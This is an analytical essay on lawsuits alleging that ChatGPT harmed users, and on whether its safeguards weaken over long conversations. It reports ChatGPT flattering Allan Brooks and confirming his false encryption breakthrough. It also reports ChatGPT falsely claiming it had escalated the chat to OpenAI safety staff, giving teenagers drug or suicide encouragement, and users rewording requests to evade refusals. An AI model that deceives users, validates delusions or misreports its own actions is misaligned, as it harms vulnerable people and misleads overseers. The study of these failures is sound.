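The February exchange comes from the radio station WHMI, which dates it to 2023, nine months before Sam began asking about drugs in SFGATE's account. But WHMI also places it "months" before Sam talked with his mother in May 2025, so 2025 is more likely.

### A new model, rewording or months of use

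Sam's parents attribute the change mainly to GPT-4o. Roth reports in *Family sues OpenAI after teen's overdose death* that they claim ChatGPT shut down conversations about drugs before the update and joined in afterward. The article dates the update to April 2024, a few weeks before the actual launch. According to PPC Land (2026), the parents also allege that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to increase engagement.

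If they are right, duration of use was not the main cause, because a new user would have received the same advice from GPT-4o on the first day. The November 2023 refusal fits this account, since an older model must have written it. The February exchange fits less well. If it took place in 2025, ChatGPT was still warning Sam about a dangerous combination some nine months after GPT-4o's launch. The December request also fits less well. Particle.news lists it as an example of Sam rephrasing his questions to get around the safeguards, which he would not have needed to do if GPT-4o had simply stopped refusing.

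OECD's *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, puts more of the responsibility on the user. It describes a system that first refused and that Sam later "manipulated" into giving dangerous advice. WHMI describes a teenager who got a warning and asked again about a smaller amount. "Manipulated" is a strong word for that, and a safeguard that fails when a user does that is weak. But because Sam changed the question, the contrast between the early and late replies overstates how much ChatGPT changed.

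The number of questions matters as well. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* describes repeated requests over about 18 months and an allegation that ChatGPT "sometimes" gave guidance. Suppose ChatGPT had a constant 5 percent chance of giving harmful advice each time Sam asked. It would probably refuse his first question, but over 50 questions the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. An unreliable but unchanging safeguard would therefore usually produce a log that opens with a refusal and later contains dangerous advice. Repeated asking does not explain the change in tone so easily, because "Hell yes" is very different from a stock refusal.

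Conversation length could have contributed too, but there is almost no evidence either way. The 2023 refusal came in a conversation that ended after one more message from Sam. No published account gives the number of messages before the later advice. SFGATE describes Sam as becoming "closer and closer" to ChatGPT, but that refers to months of use, not the length of any conversation.

The new model and Sam's persistence seem the likeliest explanations for now, because some evidence with known dates supports both. That evidence is thin, and it comes from reporters' summaries of logs the family selected.

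OpenAI has expressed sympathy without accepting responsibility. According to WHMI, a spokesperson called the overdose "heartbreaking" in January 2026, and the company said ChatGPT is prohibited from offering detailed guidance on illicit drug use. After the parents sued in May, OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that its thoughts were with the family. If the prohibition was already in force in 2025, the later replies broke OpenAI's own rules. Such a rule would weaken the claim that the company removed the safeguard on purpose, although it would not prove that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o well enough to follow it.

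### What the full logs could show

Zane's last conversation is already public, so the most useful missing record is the five-week conversation from May 31 to July 4. It contains several disclosures, at least one of which probably prompted a reply with a hotline number. With the full text, researchers could have the replies scored blind, as with Juliana Peralta's chats, and order them by message number instead of date. If similar disclosures got fewer referrals as the conversation grew, that would be evidence of a length effect, though only for one user, and only if OpenAI also disclosed which model version wrote each reply. OpenAI's records could also show whether the seven goodbyes were edits.

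Sam's log could separate more of the explanations because it spans the arrival of GPT-4o and probably contains many conversations. For each drug question, researchers would need the date, the model, the number of earlier messages in that conversation and whether Sam was rewording a question ChatGPT had just refused. If harmful advice jumped within days of the switch to GPT-4o, even in new conversations, that would point to the model. If the advice came mostly after rewording, persistence would be the better explanation. If harmful answers to the opening messages of new conversations rose slowly with no change of model, that would suggest saved memory or something else tied to duration of use. Evidence for a length effect would be that, repeatedly and on the same model, ChatGPT refused a question near the start of a conversation and answered a similar one later in it.

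## Brooks v. OpenAI: a case with a complete transcript

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that put the world's computer security at risk. He recovered within weeks and sued OpenAI that November. He let outsiders, including The New York Times and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read his chats from May in full. In most of the death cases, by contrast, families and their lawyers chose which excerpts to release.

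Brooks alleges that ChatGPT caused delusions, not suicidal thoughts, so crisis referrals matter less here. The unsafe replies in his case are those that confirmed a false and dangerous belief.

### From pi to broken encryption

Brooks had used ChatGPT for about two years, for emails, recipes and questions such as whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog, he recalled in an interview carried by Michigan Public. In May he asked it to explain pi in simple terms. It gave a correct definition and offered a diagram.

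Brooks offered ChatGPT his own opinion that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "an incredibly insightful way to put it". This is the first flattery quoted in his amended complaint, which the Tech Justice Law Project and a second firm wrote.

Brooks and ChatGPT went on to develop a theory that numbers can "emerge" over time, which ChatGPT named chronoarithmics. When Brooks asked whether the theory solved many mathematical mysteries, ChatGPT still hedged, writing that it might "if we're right in even a partial sense". ChatGPT later told him that simulations had worked and that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments.

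ChatGPT had stopped hedging by 2:56 a.m. on May 13. When Brooks asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, it replied that he was not hallucinating and had "cracked 1024-bit keys". He had asked about pi earlier that month, so ChatGPT went from a correct answer to a plainly false one in less than two weeks.

On May 19 he told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that his claims looked wild from the outside and that he had barely slept for days, but then told him he was neither manic nor delusional. By then it was also helping him write warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. When nobody answered, it told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable".

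### Three weeks, several conversations

| Measure | Reported amount | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 21 days | |
| Time spent | More than 300 hours | About 14 hours a day |
| Text | More than a million words, on about 3,000 pages | About 48,000 words a day |
| Requests for a reality check | More than 50 | About one every six hours of use |

The complaint gives the days, hours and reality checks. Futurism cites the Times for the page count, and Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (2025) gives the word count. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) lists a news report with the same number of days and hours.

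These figures describe the duration and intensity of use, not the length of any conversation. Nolan refers to a single conversation of more than a million words, but the complaint mentions several conversations, and Adler analyzed one of them separately. A million words was also far more than GPT-4o, the model Brooks blames, could take as input at once, so by the last week it must have been working from part of the record, plus whatever saved memory supplied.

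Within a week of Brooks's first questions about his theory, ChatGPT urged him to buy a subscription, and he did. The subscription probably gave him the broader memory that OpenAI had introduced in April, which may have carried the delusion into each new conversation he opened.

The complaint contains some careless errors. It alleges the loss of "her job and apartment", apparently in text copied from another plaintiff's case, and it mentions a "fatal injury" although Brooks is alive. It dates Adler's analysis to October 2024, seven months before the chats took place. Copied text matters more in the allegation that ChatGPT changed "without warning" in 2025. Jacob Irwin's complaint, written by the same lawyers, contains almost the same phrase, so Irwin and Brooks may not be independent witnesses to a change in the product.

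The complaint also describes Brooks's life before May 2025 as normal and reports no history of mental illness. It doesn't mention his divorce, during which, according to Futurism, he liquidated his recruiting business. Stress from the divorce could have affected what he wrote and how readily he believed ChatGPT's replies, though it doesn't excuse those replies.

### More than 50 reality checks

Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether any of it was real. When he once asked it to be honest about whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." The complaint alleges that he made more than 50 such requests and that ChatGPT reassured him every time.

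These requests are valuable evidence because Brooks, unlike Adam Raine, asked more or less the same thing for three weeks. If ChatGPT really failed every time, including the first, its failure rate could not rise after that, so any decline in the chance of an honest answer must have come before the first request.

The later answers could still have been worse than the earlier ones. In the quoted replies, ChatGPT went from saying "if we're right" to telling Brooks on May 19 that he had caught the edge of something massive. A count that treats both replies as failures would not show that difference.

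The May 19 reply also shows how a long history can make a reply worse. ChatGPT argued that the brother "doesn't know what I know", and said that Brooks had worked methodically and stayed grounded. It used his requests for outside verification as evidence that he was not delusional. A chatbot without the history could not have made that argument. The history also contained the sleepless nights and the increasingly extreme claims, which a safer model would have treated as reasons for concern.

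### Adler's analysis

Adler, who had left OpenAI after four years there, published an analysis of the Brooks chats in his online newsletter in October 2025. He read more than a million words, but his best-known figures come from one conversation, titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel".

Adler scored ChatGPT's replies in that conversation with classifiers, programs that check a message for a particular feature. OpenAI developed them for research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released them publicly, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. The complaint reproduces Adler's chart, which gives the total only as more than 200 replies. All four percentages fit a total of 220, so the last column uses that number.

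| Feature | Share of replies flagged | Replies, if there were 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed the user's uniqueness | 90.9% | 200 |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% | 189 |
| Excessive validation | 83.2% | 183 |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% | 180 |

Landymore applies the first two percentages to ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in general. Adler is more careful and notes in his caption that the rate "varies by conversation". He doesn't explain in the chart why he picked this conversation. If he picked it because it looked extreme, the rate across the whole log would be lower.

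The figures need a comparison group because GPT-4o flattered many people. The 86 percent figure would be weak evidence about delusions if the same classifiers flagged 70 percent of the model's replies to someone planning a garden, but strong evidence if they flagged only 10 percent. Brooks's own chats about recipes and emails could supply a baseline, though older versions of the model wrote many of those replies.

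Automatic labels can be wrong, too. A classifier that looks for agreement may flag a reply that agrees with something true. Human raters could check a sample, but the chart doesn't show that anyone did. The four labels also overlap too heavily to count as four separate findings. At least 77 percent of the replies must have had both of the two most common labels.

For the question of length, the main problem is that Adler's chart gives one average for the whole conversation. Suppose 31 of the 220 replies did not show unwavering agreement. Two very different conversations would produce that result:

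| | Replies 1–31 | Replies 32–220 | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at a constant rate | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Sudden change after reply 31 | 0% | 100% | 86% |

The first pattern would show no effect of length, while the second would look like a safeguard that failed early and never recovered. Adler had the data to distinguish the two, but the chart does not break the replies down by position. The first failure probably came before this conversation, because the title suggests that the conversation began after ChatGPT had named the theory, unless someone renamed it later.

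Adler's analysis is stronger evidence about detection. He told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Even a crude classifier would have flagged most of these replies. The number of other users it would also have flagged is unknown, and OpenAI would need to know it before using such an alarm.

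OpenAI told Nolan the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and said it had since improved the replies to people in distress and now encourages breaks during long sessions. Its response to the lawsuit, quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design drove him to mental*, was much the same as its statement on Zane Shamblin's death. OpenAI does not dispute the quoted replies in either statement.

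### The reports that ChatGPT never sent

After Brooks stopped believing in the theory, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it wrote that "multiple critical flags" had gone to OpenAI's safety teams and that staff would review the session by hand.

None of this was true. ChatGPT had no way to start a human review, and Landymore reports that ChatGPT also could not see whether automatic systems had flagged anything. The replies were so insistent that Adler, despite his years at the company, asked OpenAI whether it had added this ability, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

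Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. Several replies were automated or generic, and one explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A support agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards", according to the complaint. The acknowledgment is notable because it came from the defendant's side, but a support agent's email is not a technical finding, and the agent does not mention the length of the conversations in the quoted part.

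The transcript can't show whether the false reports were the final stage of a three-week decline, because Brooks had no reason to ask for a report earlier and there is no earlier answer to compare them with. ChatGPT similarly sent Zane Shamblin false messages about a human taking over. A tester could send Brooks's demand in a new conversation to find out whether a long history was necessary, but nobody appears to have published that test.

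The false reports fit another pattern in the log, in which ChatGPT gave Brooks whatever he was asking for at the time. When he wanted proof of his theory, it produced successful simulations. On May 24, near the end of the three weeks, after he had rejected the theory, it admitted that none of it was real, "Not even a little". If the accumulated text alone had determined the replies, ChatGPT should have kept defending the theory. The earlier text may have had some influence, since ChatGPT did defend the theory when Brooks first confronted it and gave way only after a long exchange, but his change of mind seems to have had more.

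### Asking another chatbot

Brooks began to doubt the theory after he described it to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Gemini put the chance that his discoveries were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

A chatbot with the long conversation history confirmed the theory, while another without it rejected the theory immediately. This informal comparison suggests that the history contributed to the failure and that a 2025 chatbot was capable of recognizing the problem.

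But Gemini was a different model and may have been less sycophantic than GPT-4o. It also had no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with. Brooks gave it a summary, and three weeks of claims condensed into a few paragraphs probably sound less believable than the same claims introduced one at a time. He may also have framed the question more skeptically by then.

The Times journalists partly filled this gap. If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website of a book about the danger of human extinction from AI, reports that they tested whether the second chatbot could start behaving the same way, and found that it could. The page uses the case to argue that models can recognize harmful behavior and still engage in it. It does not describe how the journalists ran the test or how much of Brooks's history they used.

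| | Without the history | With a long delusional conversation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | No published result | Confirmed the theory |
| Gemini | Rejected the theory | Slipped as well, in the Times test |

The Gemini row is better evidence than the contrast between the two chatbots because it at least keeps the brand the same, which makes it less likely that Brooks was saved only by switching to a sounder model. The empty cell would have been the easiest to fill. In May 2025, Brooks could have turned off memory, opened a new ChatGPT conversation and pasted in the summary he gave Gemini. If ChatGPT had rejected the theory, as Gemini did, the conversation history would be the likely cause. Praise for the theory would have meant that GPT-4o's general tendency to flatter was enough to explain much of what happened.

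Later research suggests that both the model and the conversation history matter. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) describes a test of five models with the same delusional history at three lengths. GPT-4o and two others tended to get worse as the history grew, while the other two intervened more strongly.

### Finding the first failure

Researchers can use the complete log to calculate the rate of bad replies, which they can't do with excerpts, because it contains the good replies too. It also preserves the order of the replies, so researchers can find out when that rate changed.

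Finding the first failure in the transcript requires deciding what counts as one. A strict definition would include only replies that confirm something false, such as telling Brooks that he had cracked encryption keys. A looser one would also include flattery, such as calling a remark "incredibly insightful." On the strict definition, the earliest dated failure in the complaint is from May 13, though the real first failure could be days earlier. On the looser definition, the first failure probably came within the first few exchanges about pi. Conversation length might help explain an unsafe reply at message 600, but it isn't needed to explain one at message six.

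The next step would be to split the log into its separate conversations and number the replies in each, which would help separate the effect of conversation length from that of how long Brooks had been using ChatGPT. If length was the problem, ChatGPT should have answered Brooks's reality checks more honestly at the start of each new conversation and less honestly as it grew. If the problem was memory, or GPT-4o's general tendency to agree, new conversations should have started about as badly as the previous ones ended. The allegation that ChatGPT failed all of the more than 50 checks favors the second pattern, provided that some of them came early in a conversation.

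Raters scoring the replies blind would also need to see Brooks's messages, because ChatGPT may have become more extreme only as fast as he did. Even if its replies clearly became more extreme, one user's transcript could not separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of his growing conviction.

Replaying the log with the same reality check inserted at several points in the conversation could remove that confounder. Researchers would need OpenAI's help to identify the version of GPT-4o that Brooks used, reconstruct what saved memory had added to the input, and run the model again.

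## What complaints select and what stays sealed

Allan Brooks let outsiders read his chats from May 2025 in full, and Zane Shamblin's parents published his last conversation. In most of the other cases, the public has only the replies that one side chose to quote. This makes it very hard to judge whether safety fails as conversations get longer, because the answer depends on how many replies were safe, how many were not, and their order.

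### How selection can produce a decline

A complaint has to persuade a judge, and often reporters too. On the day the Raines sued, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) issued a press release that began with homework help and then alleged that ChatGPT "ingratiated itself into Adam's life" over several months. Other accounts open similarly, Zane's with a computer science exercise, Sam Nelson's with homework and Brooks's with recipes.

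These openings are probably accurate, since most people start with ordinary tasks. But a correct answer about geometry doesn't show how ChatGPT would have answered a suicidal message that same day, so it is a poor baseline for safety. The quoted part of ChatGPT's reply to Adam's first quoted disclosure, in December 2024, already lacked a referral.

Lawyers also quote a chatbot's bad replies but only summarize its good ones. Raine and Raine quote ChatGPT's worst messages at length, but they summarize its replies to Adam's repeated statements that he would die that night as "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". A reader cannot tell how long those suggestions were or whether they included a hotline.

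Even a lawyer who looks only for the worst replies will tend to find them late in the log. By the rough estimate from the Raines' press summary, Adam had about 18 chats with self-harm language in January and 682 in March. Suppose ChatGPT's replies were no worse in March than in January, so that each of these 700 chats was equally likely to contain the worst reply. The chance that the worst reply came from March would then be 682/700, or about 97 percent. A complaint built from such replies would appear to show ChatGPT getting worse even if it had not changed.

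The lawyers may have quoted everything accurately. A complaint has to state facts that support a claim, and nobody expects it to be a fair sample.

### OpenAI's own selection

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a blog post published the day it filed its answer, OpenAI wrote that the Raines' original complaint included "selective portions" of Adam's chats that needed more context. It said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited in public and had submitted the transcripts under seal. In the answer, OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused his death, as Bloomberg Law reported. Because the transcripts were sealed, the public could not check either side's account.

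It is unclear how much the court received. Tuquero described the sealed material as the full transcripts, but Dataconomy described it as excerpts from Adam's logs.

There are decent reasons to keep a dead teenager's private messages out of public view, but by December 17, 2025, neither side was publicly asking to seal everything. That day OpenAI added a note to its post saying that the Raine family had chosen to keep only a select portion under seal, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. It is unclear how much the court has unsealed since. The Washington Post's analysis, ten days after the note, still depended on data from the family's lawyers.

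In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked readers to "reserve judgment" because initial filings often leave out many circumstances. This sensible advice also applies to OpenAI's own filings.

OpenAI's defense in the Tumbler Ridge cases has the same weakness as its count of more than 100 referrals in Adam's case. The suits concern Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. On December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits and accused the plaintiffs of quoting her chats selectively. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

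Those are large numbers, but we can't calculate a refusal rate without knowing how many dangerous requests she made. If she made 2,000, about 200 were not refused, but if she made 10,000, about 8,200 were not. The totals also don't show whether the refusals came early or late, or how many were repeated refusals of one reworded request.

### Adams v. OpenAI: chats that the user chose

In the case over Suzanne Adams's death, the user, her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, was the first to select the chats. TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025) reports that he had posted some of them on Instagram and YouTube. In chats quoted in the lawsuit, ChatGPT told him that he was "100% being monitored and targeted" and that a blinking printer in his mother's home was tracking his movements. It suggested that she was either knowingly protecting the printer or had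 been conditioned by someone.

Soelberg believed that people were spying on him, so he presumably posted ChatGPT replies that supported this belief. If ChatGPT ever advised him to see a doctor, he had little reason to post that. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reported that a bank sued as executor of his mother's estate. The bank seems to have had to choose from the replies he had posted.

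The public chats may be missing the most important exchanges. Fortune reported that they contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother. They can show that ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed a delusion, but not whether it did so from the beginning or only after hundreds of messages, or what it wrote just before the killing.

Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the full chat history. According to TechBriefly, the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement. The account belonged to the man who killed Adams, so her executor is in a weaker position than the Raines, who could access their own son's account. The man's estate is suing separately in federal court and probably has a better claim to the logs than hers does.

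Since then, the San Francisco Superior Court has added the bank's case to the coordinated proceeding despite the bank's objection, and OpenAI has tried and failed to stop the federal suit. OpenAI does not appear to have made the full history public in either case.

### What judges have unsealed

The most important ruling on access so far came in the Tumbler Ridge suits. British Columbia's government had also tried to get Van Rootselaar's chats. In September 2026 its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI would not share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

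On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for the Northern District of California refused to seal the logs as a whole. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her order. OpenAI had to show specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual right to see court records, and Corley found that it had not "met [its] burden". She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the chats.

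OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The company also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT. That ruling could matter in other cases, since a company might cite the same law to withhold a dead user's chats.

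Corley set the release for December 8. She allowed narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, including of practical advice on making weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to propose how to file those conversations under seal. But she refused to hide possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" are a central issue in the cases.

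The logs could be unusually useful for distinguishing between possible causes of unsafe replies. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and she opened another. The new account would have had the same user but no saved memory or earlier conversations. If ChatGPT's replies were more cautious at first on the second account, the accumulated history probably mattered. If they were just as unsafe from the first day, the model or her way of asking would be a better explanation.

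The comparison would be rough, because Van Rootselaar by then had practice getting around refusals, and the two sides disagree about whether updates in fall 2025 made violent content easier to obtain. A failure rate calculated without the redacted conversations about weapons could also be too low, since those conversations may contain many of the most dangerous replies.

Outsiders can also ask a court to unseal records. A technology law clinic at New York University asked a judge to unseal parts of the record in a defamation suit against OpenAI, though the clinic was not a party. The judge agreed in *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) because nobody had shown that the harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. The case was easy because neither side opposed the request. Researchers who wanted Adam Raine's transcripts would probably face more resistance, and neither ruling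 binds Judge Schulman in San Francisco.

### Many suits, fewer independent observations

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims from that one shooting. Each plaintiff may have suffered a separate injury, but as evidence about long conversations, the claims all depend on one user's chats.

| Suits | Number | What they share | Separate users whose chats are at issue |
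|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge victims and families | 37 | One shooter's logs | 1 |
| Estates of Adams and Soelberg | 2 | One user's logs | 1 |
| Attorneys general, October 14, 2026 | 8 | Lawyers and long identical passages | No single user |
| Tech Justice Law's California suits | About 16 | Lawyers and legal theories | Up to 16 |

The eight states sued separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found that they used the same outside lawyers and that large passages of their complaints were identical. An allegation that all eight make in the same words therefore counts as one allegation. Florida's suit came earlier and is separate, but it isn't based on much first-hand knowledge. Apart from the defendants' public statements, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs makes its allegations "upon information and belief", which means it believes them but does not know them directly. Many of its footnotes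 cite news articles. Reporters also draw on complaints, so the same claim can pass between articles and complaints and seem better supported each time.

Private plaintiffs share lawyers as well. Jay Edelson represents both the Raines and the Adams estate. Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints in California with other firms before it added four in October 2026. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) begins with the same four claims as the Raines' amended complaint, in the same order. The claims allege defective design and failure to warn, first under strict liability and then under negligence.

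This overlap makes repeated claims about weakening safeguards much less informative. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, and any lawyer could put that into a complaint from then on. If lawyers would include it whether or not a client's own chats showed a decline, its presence is no evidence about those chats, and twelve complaints that repeat it would add almost nothing to the first.

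ChatGPT wrote the quoted replies to Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking in separate chats, although lawyers with similar aims selected what the public has read. If all three received the same kind of reply, that is better evidence of a general tendency in the model than three complaints that make the same legal argument.

### What close reading of the excerpts can support

Roine and colleagues used literary close reading on chats quoted in the Raine and Shamblin complaints, with shorter quotations from other cases. They reported that assurances such as "I'm here" and "I'm still here" recur in all of the suicide complaints they cite. They also identified familiar story templates. In one, ChatGPT is the only loyal friend of a misunderstood young man. In a later one, it is a coach who encourages him to carry out his suicide plan.

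They acknowledge that lawyers had built a narrative from the logs by choosing excerpts that supported their arguments, and they do not address whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. Still, a single authentic quotation is enough to prove that ChatGPT could write such a reply, and when several users received similar wording, one person's writing style is unlikely to explain it. But excerpts can't show how often such replies occurred or whether people who were never in danger received them too.

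Claims about the order of events are harder to support. Roine and colleagues see a "tragic, distinct narrative arc" in both cases, moving through struggle toward a beautiful death. In Zane's case, they trace it to a story pattern in ChatGPT's training data. Some of that arc may come from the lawyers, who had already arranged the excerpts into a story.

Zane's full last conversation allows a partial check on the complaint's excerpts. Within about half an hour, ChatGPT was already telling him that it was "here for it" if this was his last night, and praising his goodbye note. That looks less like the result of a gradual decline than the excerpts suggest, although ChatGPT's responses could still have worsened gradually over the months before that night.

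### What a ruling or a verdict would settle

A ruling on OpenAI's motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases can settle little about the chats at this stage. The company argues that it has no "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" would when a patient threatens an identifiable person. If Corley agrees, the negligence claims could fail without any finding on what ChatGPT wrote. If she disagrees, she will have only assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Either way, she would not normally decide whether 1,800 refusals was a good record.

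A trial would test the facts, but a civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, which differs from the scientific standard. The jury might conclude that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in one person's death, but nobody can establish from a single death that chatbot safety gets worse as conversations get longer.

The failure-to-warn claims bear most directly on whether chatbot safeguards weaken in long conversations. A family could argue that OpenAI knew about this weakening and did not tell users. To win on that theory, the family would need evidence that it was real. But juries usually answer short questions on a form and don't explain their reasons. Unless the form asked specifically about conversation length, a verdict that OpenAI failed to warn could be based on a different danger, such as flattery or emotional dependence.

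The most informative ruling might come before trial, if an expert wants to testify that safety falls as conversations grow longer. The judge may first have to decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. That would force both sides to explain how they separated the effect of conversation length from the effects of the user's condition and the model version. The judge would not decide whether the expert's conclusion was correct.

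### What discovery could add

Copyright cases against OpenAI show how many chat logs discovery can reach. In New York, news organizations and other plaintiffs asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI called this "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court and argued that it was disproportionate to the needs of the case. A judge upheld the orders to produce the logs on January 5, 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

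A sample like that could include many long conversations that ended without harm, which are missing from the lawsuits over deaths. If each log contains a whole conversation, researchers could compare the chatbot's responses to a crisis early in a conversation with its responses much later. But the plaintiffs obtained the logs to look for copied news articles, and they presumably can't share them with safety researchers. People who have very long conversations may also differ from those who don't, so even 20 million logs would not remove every confounder.

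Discovery also reaches private documents and testimony, with mixed results. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the magistrate judge in the New York litigation ordered OpenAI to hand over the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. She also found that a witness chosen to testify on the company's behalf was not properly prepared and that his answers "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. Lawyers in the suicide cases could meet the same difficulty if they ask who at OpenAI knew about problems in long conversations, and when.

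For those cases, OpenAI's internal tests could be even better evidence than the complete logs, because its staff can vary only a conversation's length. In February 2026 the company described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. If it ran similar tests on GPT-4o before Adam Raine's death, the results could show whether safety fell with length and what OpenAI knew. If it did not, the families could argue that it was careless, but the effect of length on the model he used would remain unmeasured.

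## Extreme cases and missing denominators

Full transcripts would solve the problem of selective quotation, but the cases themselves would still be selected. Each log in these lawsuits became evidence because somebody died or came to harm, which statisticians call selection on the outcome. Such a sample can't show how often long conversations go wrong, and it can make a chatbot with a constant failure rate look like one that gets worse as a conversation goes on.

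### From a death to a headline

The public reads about a case only after someone comes to harm, a relative finds the chats, a lawyer takes the case, and reporters cover the filing.

Chat records are easy to miss. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT, but not her parents, her therapist or her best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. If nobody had opened those chats, her death would have appeared not to involve a chatbot.

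Mathias Habib's family took months to file a lawsuit. After he died in April 2026, Lebanese security forces examined his devices, and the family went three months without information. His father eventually found American lawyers, who sued in October, and Tech Justice Law issued a press release two days later. Focal News reports that he is the first plaintiff from the Middle East among the 33 coordinated suits. People use ChatGPT all over the world, but families who never find an American lawyer are missing from the record, whatever their chat logs contain.

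A long log probably makes each step after the death more likely. Relatives notice a chatbot that someone used for hours a day. A lawyer has more replies to choose from and a better argument that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the death, and reporters can write about thousands of messages. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how such advantages multiply:

| Step | Short logs | Long logs |
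|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people who confided in a chatbot | 900 | 100 |
| Family finds the chats | 20%, leaving 180 | 60%, leaving 60 |
| Lawyer files a suit | 2%, leaving 3.6 | 20%, leaving 12 |
| Press covers it | 50%, leaving 1.8 | 90%, leaving 10.8 |

Long logs account for 10 percent of the deaths here and 86 percent of the cases that reach the press. The real filter is not absolute, since a suit can be based on a handful of conversations. Mathias's father found the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions, though those sessions may have been long.

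People who had long conversations and came to no harm hardly ever appear in court, and neither do people who came to harm after short ones. Without counts of both groups, nobody can calculate whether long conversations are more dangerous than short ones.

OpenAI also hears from a biased sample, because it can get messages from people who recovered but not from people who died. In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Sam Altman said he hears "all day" about lives ChatGPT has saved, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript* (2025).

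### A constant chance that looks like a decline

Suppose that every crisis message has a 0.5 percent chance of getting an unsafe reply, no matter how many messages came before it. This example is invented, and it has no length effect by design. The chance that a user gets at least one unsafe reply after *n* crisis messages is 1 − 0.995^*n*:

| Crisis messages sent | Expected unsafe replies | Chance of at least one |
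|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 400 | 2 | 87% |

The user who sends 400 messages is about 18 times as likely as the user who sends ten to have an unsafe reply somewhere in the log. If lawyers look for logs with unsafe replies, they will find them mostly among the heaviest users they hear from.

Those logs will also seem to show a decline in safety, for the same reason that repeated questions could have produced an apparent decline in Sam Nelson's log. Among users who send 400 crisis messages and get at least one unsafe reply, 94 percent get at least ten safe replies first, and half of these users get their first unsafe reply after about the 113th message.

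The effect is stronger if an unsafe reply helps cause the death, because the death ends the log. In the extreme case, where the first unsafe reply is always fatal, every log that reaches a court consists of safe replies followed by one unsafe reply. Every log would then appear to show safety failing as the conversation went on, even if the chance of an unsafe reply was the same for each message.

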